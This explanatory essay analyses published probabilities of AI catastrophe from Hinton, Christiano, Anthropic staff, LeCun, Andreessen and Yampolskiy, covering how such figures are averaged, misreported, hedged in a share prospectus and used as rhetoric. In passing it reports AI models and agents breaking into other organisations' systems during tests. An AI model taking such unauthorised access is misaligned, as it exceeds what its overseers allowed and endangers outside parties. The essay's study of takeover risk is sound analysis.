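Suppose Ada's independent impression is 50 per cent, Ben's is 5 and Cleo's is 20. Ada averages hers with Ben's and publishes 27.5. Ben, who doesn't know that his own view is already in that number, averages it with his 5 and publishes 16.25. Cleo then averages both published figures with her 20 and gets 21.25.

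| | Independent impression | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 27.5% |
| Ben | 5% | 16.25% |
| Cleo | 20% | 21.25% |

The gap between the highest and lowest figures has shrunk from 45 percentage points to about 11, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Cleo has also unknowingly given Ben's impression 42 per cent of the weight and Ada's only 25. An outsider who sees three researchers give figures close to 20 per cent may think each confirms the others.

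Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent takes into account the views of people he knows, some of whom have surely given weight to his, so averaging it with their figures would count the same opinions several times. His figure above 50 per cent is more useful for averaging, even if the lower range is the better guide to what to do.

### Christiano's separate answers

Paul Christiano published "My views on 'doom'" on 27 April 2023. He had led research at OpenAI on aligning language models with what people want, and then founded a research organisation that works on the same problem. He said he wrote the post largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He answered three questions separately, using "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

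| Outcome | Probability | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths from other causes; 15% some other way |

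*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows that the three outcomes overlap, so adding 22, 20 and 46 would count some cases twice. The 11 per cent for deaths in a takeover, for example, is part of both the 22 and the 20. Within each row, the parts do add up to the total. One reader pointed out that the 7 per cent for a later takeover has no deadline, while the 46 per cent that includes it does. Christiano replied that nearly all the takeover risk falls within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two.

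Christiano described the numbers as best guesses meant to communicate what he believed, and did not claim to have a calibrated model that produced them. Only the 15 per cent had much to do with his job. He advised readers not to defer to it, and "definitely" not to defer to anything else in the post. He also warned that his answers changed from day to day, usually without any new evidence. He might say 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. He wrote that readers should treat the numbers "as having 0.5 significant figures".

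A swing from 33 to 66 per cent moves the odds from about 1:2 to about 2:1. That should require evidence about four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Christiano concedes that he usually has no such evidence. Most people's figures would probably swing in the same way if they were asked every day, but few people admit it.

### How the qualifications get lost

Six days after the post, The Independent ran a story headlined "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Christiano had left OpenAI well before it released ChatGPT. More importantly, 50 per cent was roughly his figure for any irreversibly bad future, including ones in which AI never takes over and most people live. A reader who took "doom" to mean mass death would have been given two and a half times his figure for that outcome.

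The 50 could also have been an answer to a different question. In the comments under his post, Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at about 50 per cent if nobody tried to avoid it, and at 15 per cent if things went as he expected.

Reports of both Hinton's lower and higher figures leave out some of his qualifications. The reporter for The News International quoted his "not an unreasonable estimate" in full, but wrote a few lines earlier that he told the BBC there was "over a 10% probability" of extinction. The earlier line turns his agreement that a guess is reasonable into a forecast, and 10 per cent into more than 10. Snoswell and colleagues give the 10 to 20 per cent without the remark about wild guesses. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Hinton's "more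 than 50 percent" from 2024. The page fairly labels this a personal estimate, but the quotation ends before he gives the 10 to 20 per cent figure.

So two people can accurately cite the same answer at METR and disagree about whether Hinton thinks humanity will probably survive. It is worth finding the original sentence before treating a published p(doom) as a report of belief or a social signal, because the missing words often show what the speaker meant.

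### Imprecise credences

Both men seem uncomfortable with a single number, and some philosophers think a single number is often the wrong way to describe a belief. They represent a person's state of mind by a range or set of probabilities instead, which they call an imprecise credence. Someone who knows a coin is fair has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. If she has been told only that another coin is bent, she might have a credence anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, with nothing to favour one value over the rest. (Many people just say "50 per cent" in that situation, meaning "I don't know".)

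Someone torn between theories can still have a precise credence. If Ada gives equal weight to a theory on which catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance and one on which it has a 2 per cent chance, her overall credence is exactly 46 per cent. It becomes imprecise if she can't say how much weight each theory deserves.

Hinton's remarks fit this account well. He thinks nobody can give a sensible estimate, but he also thinks 1 per cent is foolish. The first remark would be puzzling if he had a precise credence of 15 per cent, as would the second if he had no opinion at all. Both make sense if his credence is a range with a lower end well above 1 per cent.

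Christiano's figures are harder to interpret. He gives a different single number each time, but if his credence were the whole range from 33 to 66 per cent, he could give that range every day. One reader suggested that he treat each day's answer as a sample and report the average. That would make sense if he had a steady underlying credence, but he may not.

Small bribes could help distinguish an exact credence from a range. Someone might be unable to choose between £100 if an AI system escapes its developer's control by a certain date and £100 if a fair coin lands heads. If her credence in an escape is exactly 50 per cent, raising either prize to £101 should decide her choice. If her credence is a range from 33 to 66 per cent, the extra pound may leave her still undecided.

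Imprecise credences have problems too. The ends of a range are themselves precise, and it's hard to say why Hinton's should begin at 10 per cent and not 9. Very wide ranges also narrow little in response to evidence. Someone whose credence runs from 1 to 99 per cent, and who then sees evidence ten times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, ends up with a range from 9 to 99.9 per cent, which is still too wide to guide most decisions. A range of 10 to 20 per cent is much more useful. It supports any precaution worth taking at 10 per cent, and leaves the decision open only for precautions that become worth taking at some higher point in the range, such as 15 per cent.

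### Estimates that also serve as warnings

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton told the *Guardian* he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He added that nobody would board a bus after being told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

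Hinton still commits himself to a rough estimate when he calls his figure a warning, although a sceptic could say that he lets the number circulate as an estimate and retreats to calling it a warning when somebody attacks it. People board buses every day knowing that there is some tiny chance of a crash, so his bus example works only if the probability is roughly right, even if he can't say whether it is 10 per cent or 20. Huang is right that no body of data yields the number, but none yields a very low number either, so his objection applies equally to LeCun's figure.

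The belief reading fits Christiano's post better than it fits Hinton's interviews. Someone who wanted to signal loyalty or cause alarm would have little use for a 7 per cent chance of one kind of takeover and a 9 per cent chance of death by other means. Christiano could have left his 50 per cent figure unqualified to sound worried, or quoted only the 15 per cent figure to sound moderate. Instead, he published both, explained how they fit together and told people not to rely on them. This was a laborious approach if he only wanted his colleagues' respect.

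The best evidence that Hinton's figures report his beliefs is that he stated two figures and explained the gap between them, rejects some numbers as too low, and has given broadly the same range to several broadcasters over nearly two years. But the range has barely changed despite a much shorter time frame, and he has never made clear which figure he would act on. He probably believes the risk is at least 10 per cent, but it is much less certain that he believes it is below 50 per cent.

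Christiano gave no percentage in his most public warning. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that most people could die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He announced at the same time that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the risk. The move is some evidence that he meant the warning, but without a number nobody can tell how far his estimate had shifted from 22 per cent.

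## Anthropic's figures: interviews, a viral post and a share prospectus

Senior people at Anthropic have stated the risk from AI in interviews, on social media and in a share prospectus, which shareholders can sue over. Comparing their statements gives only a rough idea of how the setting affects the figure, because the speakers are different people describing different events.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Event | Probability |
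|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Dario Amodei, chief executive, in an interview | A catastrophe for human civilisation | 10–25% |
| September 2025 | Amodei, at an Axios conference | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, researcher, resigning on X | AI killing everyone by the end of the decade | None |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science, replying on X | AI killing everyone within ten years | Above 10% |
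| October 2026 | The company, in a filing for investors | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | None |

### Amodei's two answers

Cryptorank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* describes the event in Amodei's first answer as a catastrophe with far-reaching consequences for civilisation. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in 2025, he replied "I really hate that term" and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

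Both descriptions cover outcomes other than extinction. But Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains the 10 to 25 per cent in the same way. Like Mara, Amodei could put the probability of extinction much lower than his figure for all very bad outcomes.

The second answer is the top of the earlier range. Amodei may have grown more worried, or he may have picked one end of the range because he was on stage and the question called for a single number. His dislike of the term is slight evidence that he wasn't using it as a social signal, though many people in the field complain about the question and still answer it.

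### Coxon's resignation and the word "earnestly"

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. He followed the claim with "This is not a marketing stunt."

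Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low".

Coxon used the word "earnestly" before Hubinger did. Normally neither would have needed it, because an assertion already expresses a belief. Someone would say "I earnestly believe the bus leaves at nine" only if they had been doubted. Many people had doubted Anthropic's sincerity. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had made the accusation months before. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the interviewer had told Amodei that a cynic would call the company's talk of its mission "all marketing".

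Adding "earnestly" does little to prove that Hubinger is sincere, because a liar would add it too. But he has now said publicly that he means his figure literally, so it would be harder for him to claim later that he was speaking loosely. Hinton could still describe his own figure as a warning.

Hubinger says he earnestly believes that AI *could* kill all humans, but someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could earnestly believe that too. He gives his figure separately, in the next sentence, after "I personally think". Axios reports that inside an AI company "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and nothing in Hubinger's post rules that out. "Above 10 per cent" also covers both 11 per cent and 90 per cent.

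Some readers missed the change from "we" to "I personally". The anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, merges the two sentences, so that most of Anthropic's staff seem to give odds of 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, took more care and said he was posting in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

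Some readers, including the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the post a threat. "Warning" is the better word, because someone who makes a threat claims control over the harm and usually wants something in return for holding back. Hubinger demanded nothing and didn't claim to control the outcome. Their reading is understandable, though, because few people who warn of a danger work for a company that is building it.

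Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" and admit in private to being afraid. This goes against the marketing theory, because it would mean that the figures they give in public are lower than the ones they believe. It is one former employee's word, but Marks also said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios reporters who talked to dozens of insiders over several months found them increasingly "spooked".

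### What legal liability does to a statement

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to file a Form S-1, which describes the business and its risks. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In that section, Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

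The filing's sentence about existential risk is far more guarded than Hubinger's post. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and the concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. Investors can't tell from this sentence whether the company's managers share those concerns.

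Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot". In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had offered mock risk factors, including one in which management considers the collapse of civilisation an acceptable consequence of its mission. The joke works because management gives its own opinion, which Anthropic avoids doing in the corresponding sentence of its S-1.

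The sentence contains no probability. Mills, Nolan, ABC News and Mowshowitz all describe the filing in detail, and none of them reports a probability of catastrophe elsewhere in it. They would very likely have mentioned a p(doom) in a share prospectus.

A company has good legal reason to leave a p(doom) figure out of its S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the S-1 contains a false statement about something important, or omits a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. A court can still hold a company liable for stating an opinion it does not hold, or for leaving out facts about the basis of the opinion that make it misleading.

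Suppose Anthropic had written in its prospectus, "We believe there is a 10 per cent chance of human extinction." If the shares later collapsed, shareholders' lawyers could search the company's emails for executives who had said 25 per cent, and ask what analysis supported the 10. They would have much less to challenge in a sentence about other people's concerns. Careful lawyers would therefore have kept a number out of the prospectus whatever Amodei believed, so we can infer almost nothing about his credence from its absence.

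The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic risked little by discussing existential risk until it had to write about it under legal liability. This is true of omissions, since silence after Hubinger's post would have invited a lawsuit. But the law punishes companies much more for warning too little than for warning too much, and a warning can help a company defend itself later. The sentence in the prospectus is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought the worry too well known to omit, but weak evidence that its managers share it.

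Investors don't seem to have minded the warning. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November by selling shares at $83 each, and that the price closed 17 per cent higher that day.

Anthropic stressed different things to investors and to the public. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. But as Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Coxon called this process a gamble with people's lives. Max Tegmark accused the company of warning about it in public and boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage". Someone could sincerely hold both views if they thought the race was dangerous but would be more dangerous if a less careful company won. Even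 so, a reader who saw only the business plan would come away with a much lower p(doom) than one who saw only the posts on X.

### Sales pitch, distraction and regulatory capture

Serazio (2026), one of the better critics of these warnings, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be alarmist and still be advertising, "intentional or not". This criticism doesn't accuse anyone of lying. AI companies need vast sums of money, which investors will provide only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and a warning that AI could wipe out civilisation implies that it can also do everyday tasks such as answering emails. Serazio adds that prominent researchers and executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

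That sequence of events is weak evidence, since useful products would have attracted investors anyway. Serazio needs evidence that the warnings themselves raise demand. Researchers could look for it by showing the same product to two groups of business customers, only one of which has just read Hubinger's post, and asking what they would pay. If the group that read the post offered less, that would count against the sales theory.

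Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. It also gives companies the excuse that if the technology is this dangerous, conscientious people should build it before reckless people do. On this account, a high p(doom) is useful to the person who holds it because it justifies a job that might otherwise be hard to defend.

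Seymour also thinks the figures are wrong. In Seymour's view, a language model's "goals" only describe what it regularly does, and people who predict extinction mistake them for causes. This objection would apply regardless of motive, even to a speaker with no stake in AI. But models could still be quite dangerous if Seymour is right. Models have broken into outside systems, and Anthropic says it found no evidence that they were pursuing anything beyond their assigned tasks.

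In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that debating probabilities at all means accepting the industry's framing. He thinks technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and have done it so well that they now believe it themselves. This could explain why journalists asked so few questions about where Hubinger's 10 per cent came from. It is a less convincing explanation of where the fear of extinction began, because Ball mentions earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom had an AI company to promote.

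Stoller's complaint is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Frightened legislators may turn to the companies for advice, and strict rules suit large companies that can afford to comply with them. Stoller doubted that the leading companies were profitable and noted that they face cheaper Chinese competitors, so protection would be worth a lot to them. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as showing that Anthropic is profitable, but profitable companies also want protection from competitors.

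Regulatory capture, unlike the sales theory, explains why the warnings come with proposals for new laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposals Amodei made in November, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The cost of assessments and testing would probably weigh most on small companies, as Stoller would expect. But it would be strange for Anthropic to propose the speed limit if it only wanted to hold back its rivals, because its own business plan depends on AI that improves AI.

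### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all of these stories "clearly false". He has three arguments.

The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people who left AI companies to warn about them. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

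Alexander's argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the companies made up the danger. If many people with nothing to sell give figures of around 10 per cent, Hubinger's figure needs no special explanation. The former employees are weaker evidence than they seem, because Alexander counts those who left to raise the alarm but not those who left without a word. The argument also doesn't refute Ball, who could answer that academics have absorbed the industry's framing too. And someone can share a widespread belief while having a commercial reason to announce it a few weeks before a share sale.

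A low figure can be convenient too, as LeCun's company illustrates. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders who want to avoid regulation are among those spreading the idea that AI safety is a "psyop". If a financial motive discredits Amodei's 25 per cent, it also discredits a figure near zero from someone who invests in AI.

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped companies could cooperate on safety as AI grew more powerful. That year he also hired a policy adviser, who suggested that OpenAI help build a coalition of laboratories to avoid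 a catastrophic arms race.

All this makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares in 2026, but it doesn't establish why he states a figure now. A doctor might believe from medical school onward that a certain disease often goes undetected, and later start a company that sells a test for it. Her old lecture notes would prove that she is sincere, but the statistic on the company's brochure would still be there to sell tests, and she may have picked the most alarming of several defensible numbers. The notes also couldn't show whether, once her income depended on the test, she would have changed her mind as readily if the evidence had gone against her.

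Alexander's evidence from 2013 and 2017 is also about concern rather than probabilities, so it can't show whether Amodei would have said 25 per cent or 5 per cent in 2013. A sincere belief can also be good for business without anyone planning it. According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, so Amodei's long-standing worries may have helped the company hire people who would otherwise not have joined.

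Third, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The reaction to Coxon's post supports him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and the investor David Sacks, who has long accused Anthropic of exploiting safety fears, said the share sale "must be paused". Anyone planning a marketing campaign would have wanted to avoid both responses. There was also a legal risk, because Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 in June, and American law restricts what a company may say to promote its shares while it prepares to sell them. Few lawyers would have approved a post like Hubinger's, so it is hard to accept Seymour's description of it as "officially sanctioned".

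But companies do sometimes adopt bad plans, and this one didn't stop Anthropic from raising $81.3 billion. More importantly, Alexander's third argument works only against a deliberate plot, and Serazio, Seymour and Ball all allow that the speakers mean what they say. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that Anthropic's staff made up their fears. It doesn't settle whether commercial interests affect which fears they publicise and how high a figure they give.

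### What a listener can learn from a biased speaker

If Stoller is right that executives want stricter rules than their actual beliefs would justify, a legislator who knows this could still learn something from what they say. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk that nobody can check.

An executive has some credence in catastrophe. As far as a legislator knows, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She chooses how strict the rules should be, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to match his credence. Her loss is the square of the difference, so large errors are much worse than small ones. He wants the strictness to be 0.1 above his credence, so if his credence is 0.3, he wants 0.4. His loss is the square of the distance from the level he wants.

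If she believed whatever he told her, he would add 0.1 to his true figure. If she responded by subtracting 0.1, he would add 0.2. So she can't rely on exact figures, but a cruder message can still work. He could say only "low" or "high", where "low" means that his credence is below some cut-off *t*. Her best choice is then the middle of the range he indicates, which is *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high".

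For this to be stable, an executive whose credence is exactly *t* must have no preference between the two messages. His ideal strictness, *t* + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between her two choices:

*t* + 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 0.25

This gives *t* = 0.3, so she chooses 0.15 or 0.65. An executive at 0.25 wants her to choose 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so he truthfully says "low". An executive at 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "high".

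Adding a third message, such as "medium", doesn't work. Under the same condition, each range must be longer than the one below it by 0.4, which is four times the bias. If the lowest range had length *x*, the three would add up to 3*x* + 1.2, which is more than the available length of 1. The legislator can therefore learn at most whether his credence is above or below 0.3. She could distinguish seven ranges if the bias were 0.01, and would learn nothing if it were 0.25 or more.

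If Amodei had a bias of 0.1, a legislator could not tell from his words alone whether his credence was 10 or 25 per cent, because both are below the model's cut-off of 30 per cent. For an executive who wants the rules to be 0.1 *laxer*, the cut-off is 70 per cent, so when he says the risk is practically zero, the legislator can conclude only that his credence is below that.

The executive loses from this as well. His average loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if he could commit to giving honest figures and she believed them. An executive whose bias is publicly known therefore has a reason to look for ways to make his statements more credible.

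Nobody knows the size or even the direction of Amodei's bias. Stoller thinks executives exaggerate the danger, while Coxon says they play it down. Real speakers face consequences that the model leaves out, such as lawsuits and employees who contradict them in public, so their figures may convey more than the model allows. Legislators would benefit from hearing from people with opposite interests, or with none.

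### The training delay and other costs

Actions can be more informative than words if they require enough sacrifice. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to the September essay that called for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also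 moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Six weeks is a tiny fraction of that, but the strength of a signal depends on what the sender gives up.

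But a company with a much lower p(doom) might have done the same. Suppose six weeks of safety work would remove one hundredth of the risk. For someone who puts extinction at 25 per cent, this lowers the probability by 0.25 percentage points, equivalent to saving 20 million of the world's 8 billion people. For someone at 1 per cent, it is equivalent to saving 800,000, which is still an excellent reason to wait six weeks. And a company that gave no thought to extinction might accept a delay to stop competitors from stealing its model, or to please legislators who were about to regulate it. So the delay is decent evidence that Anthropic takes some serious risk into account, but it hardly helps to distinguish a p(doom) of 25 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

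People might expect someone who puts p(doom) at 25 per cent to do much more. Anthropic answers that stopping alone would achieve little. By Mowshowitz's account, the company told investors that it would not slow down by itself and that the whole industry would have to slow down together. This is a reasonable position for someone with a high p(doom) who expects rivals to carry on, but it also suits someone with a low p(doom) who wants to keep building. The company's conduct is therefore consistent with a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

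Anthropic has made other sacrifices that are even weaker evidence that it believes AI could cause extinction. It refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The refusal shows that Anthropic is willing to lose business over a principle, but a company could refuse such work even if it thought AI would never threaten humanity.

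Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of belief. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, just before a sale that would have let him start cashing them in. He also gained a huge audience, but few people would pay that much for one. Unlike Hubinger, who gave a number and kept his job, Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone, so his sacrifice suggests that his fear is sincere but doesn't support any particular number.

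A company could connect its p(doom) to its conduct by saying in advance what figure would make it stop. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He has already put the chance of things going really badly at one in four, and evidently does not think that is high enough to stop.

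## "More than zero", 0 per cent and 99.999999 per cent: figures as rhetoric

Amodei's 25 per cent looks like an estimate, but several other well-known p(doom) figures don't. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has said 0 per cent. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said only that his number is more than zero, while Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.999999 per cent. Nobody can measure the risk that finely, so the form of these figures suggests that the speakers were not estimating. But people can have serious arguments for strange-looking numbers, so the reasons each speaker has given are worth checking.

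### An asteroid, a nuclear war and a room full of oxygen

Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent may have begun as a comparison that someone later converted into a percentage. The campaign group PauseAI includes the figure in its *List of p(doom) values* with the note "less likely than an asteroid", and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave both the comparison and the percentage in April 2024. If so, the conversion was loose, because Toby Ord has put the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million, a hundred times lower than 0.01 per cent.

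By September 2026 LeCun had changed the comparison. Scribner reports him saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand this century. Taken literally, the new comparison therefore raised LeCun's upper limit a thousandfold in two years. He probably picked these dangers to make AI seem a minor worry, without working out how probable they were, and surely didn't mean to announce a higher estimate.

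LeCun does have arguments. In 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* summarises LeCun's view that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate. In *Munk AI debate*, one of his critics thinks they disagree mainly about engineering, because LeCun believes he knows in outline how to build human-level AI that stays subservient and the critic believes the design would fail.

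These are reasons for a low figure, but they don't easily justify one as low as LeCun's. Suppose he is 95 per cent sure that his design would work and that everyone would use it. To keep the total risk below 0.01 per cent, he would also have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that humanity would avoid catastrophe if he were wrong.

LeCun's recent comments make such confidence harder to understand. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". But a preventable accident is unlikely only if the people in charge are competent enough to prevent it, and LeCun also said that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

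The software engineer Grady Booch went much further in December 2023, comparing p(doom) to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move to one corner and suffocate him. An ordinary room holds more than 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, and each has about a one in eight chance of being in a corner that takes up an eighth of the room. The probability that they are all there at once has about 10²⁶ zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

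Nobody can be that sure of anything about AI. The chance that Booch has misunderstood some important fact about neural networks may be small, but it is far larger than that. The image must be an exaggeration, and probably expresses how silly he finds the worry. He gave separate reasons for finding it silly in a 2016 TED talk, where he argued that people would teach AI systems human values, that an AI would need control over the physical world to threaten humanity, and that people could always unplug it.

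### What 0 per cent could mean

A credence of exactly zero is strange because no new evidence can raise it. Someone with zero credence in an AI catastrophe would have to keep it at zero even while watching one happen, because evidence changes a credence by multiplying it, and any multiple of zero is zero.

People who say "0 per cent" may only be rounding, because anything under half a per cent rounds to zero. That includes figures almost 50 times LeCun's upper limit.

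Andreessen probably means something stronger. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no more wants than a toaster. If he is right, zero is a sensible answer for catastrophes in which AI wants something, but his argument covers only those. Elsewhere in the essay he accepts that bad people will use AI to do bad things, and many definitions of doom would include a plague that somebody designed with AI.

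Jensen Huang of Nvidia also gave a figure of zero in September 2026. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him telling CBS that there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. Huang's claim is more modest than Andreessen's because it covers only about four years, and someone could accept it and still be quite worried about 2040. He also said that concerns about safety were legitimate and that companies should put more engineering work into it. But he offered no calculation for the zero, although he had complained that other people's warnings were not grounded in science. He suspected the people giving them of ulterior motives, but his own company has a financial interest in AI, since it sells the chips that most of the industry runs on.

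### Yampolskiy's nines

Yampolskiy's published figures range from 99.9 to 99.999999 per cent, which are odds of about a thousand to one and about a hundred million to one. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* presents the highest figure as a reply to Elon Musk, who had said 10 to 20 per cent.

In *Roman Yampolskiy*, an episode of the technology podcast Digital Disruption, the interviewer asked Yampolskiy whether 99.99 per cent was missing a few nines. He answered, "Keep adding nines." He said he kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each of them logically added another nine.

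The arithmetic behind this can work, even though it sounds like a joke. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving the dangers he already knows about, and somebody describes an unrelated danger that it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, its overall chance of survival falls to 0.01 per cent. The probability of doom therefore gains a nine, rising from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. But the dangers aren't unrelated, because most of them require somebody to build superintelligence. If nobody does, humanity escapes all of those together.

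His main argument also leads to very high numbers without exaggeration. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (June 2024), Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation, and suggested a hundred years when Yampolskiy asked over what period. Yampolskiy replied that safety would then require the most complex software ever written to work on the first try and have no bugs for a century. He compared this "perpetual safety machine" to a perpetual motion machine.

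Suppose that a superintelligence has an 8.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.912¹⁰⁰, or about 0.01 per cent, which makes p(doom) 99.99 per cent. A yearly risk of 17 per cent gives roughly his figure of 99.999999 per cent. Many people would find yearly risks of this size believable even if they laughed at a p(doom) of 99.99 per cent.

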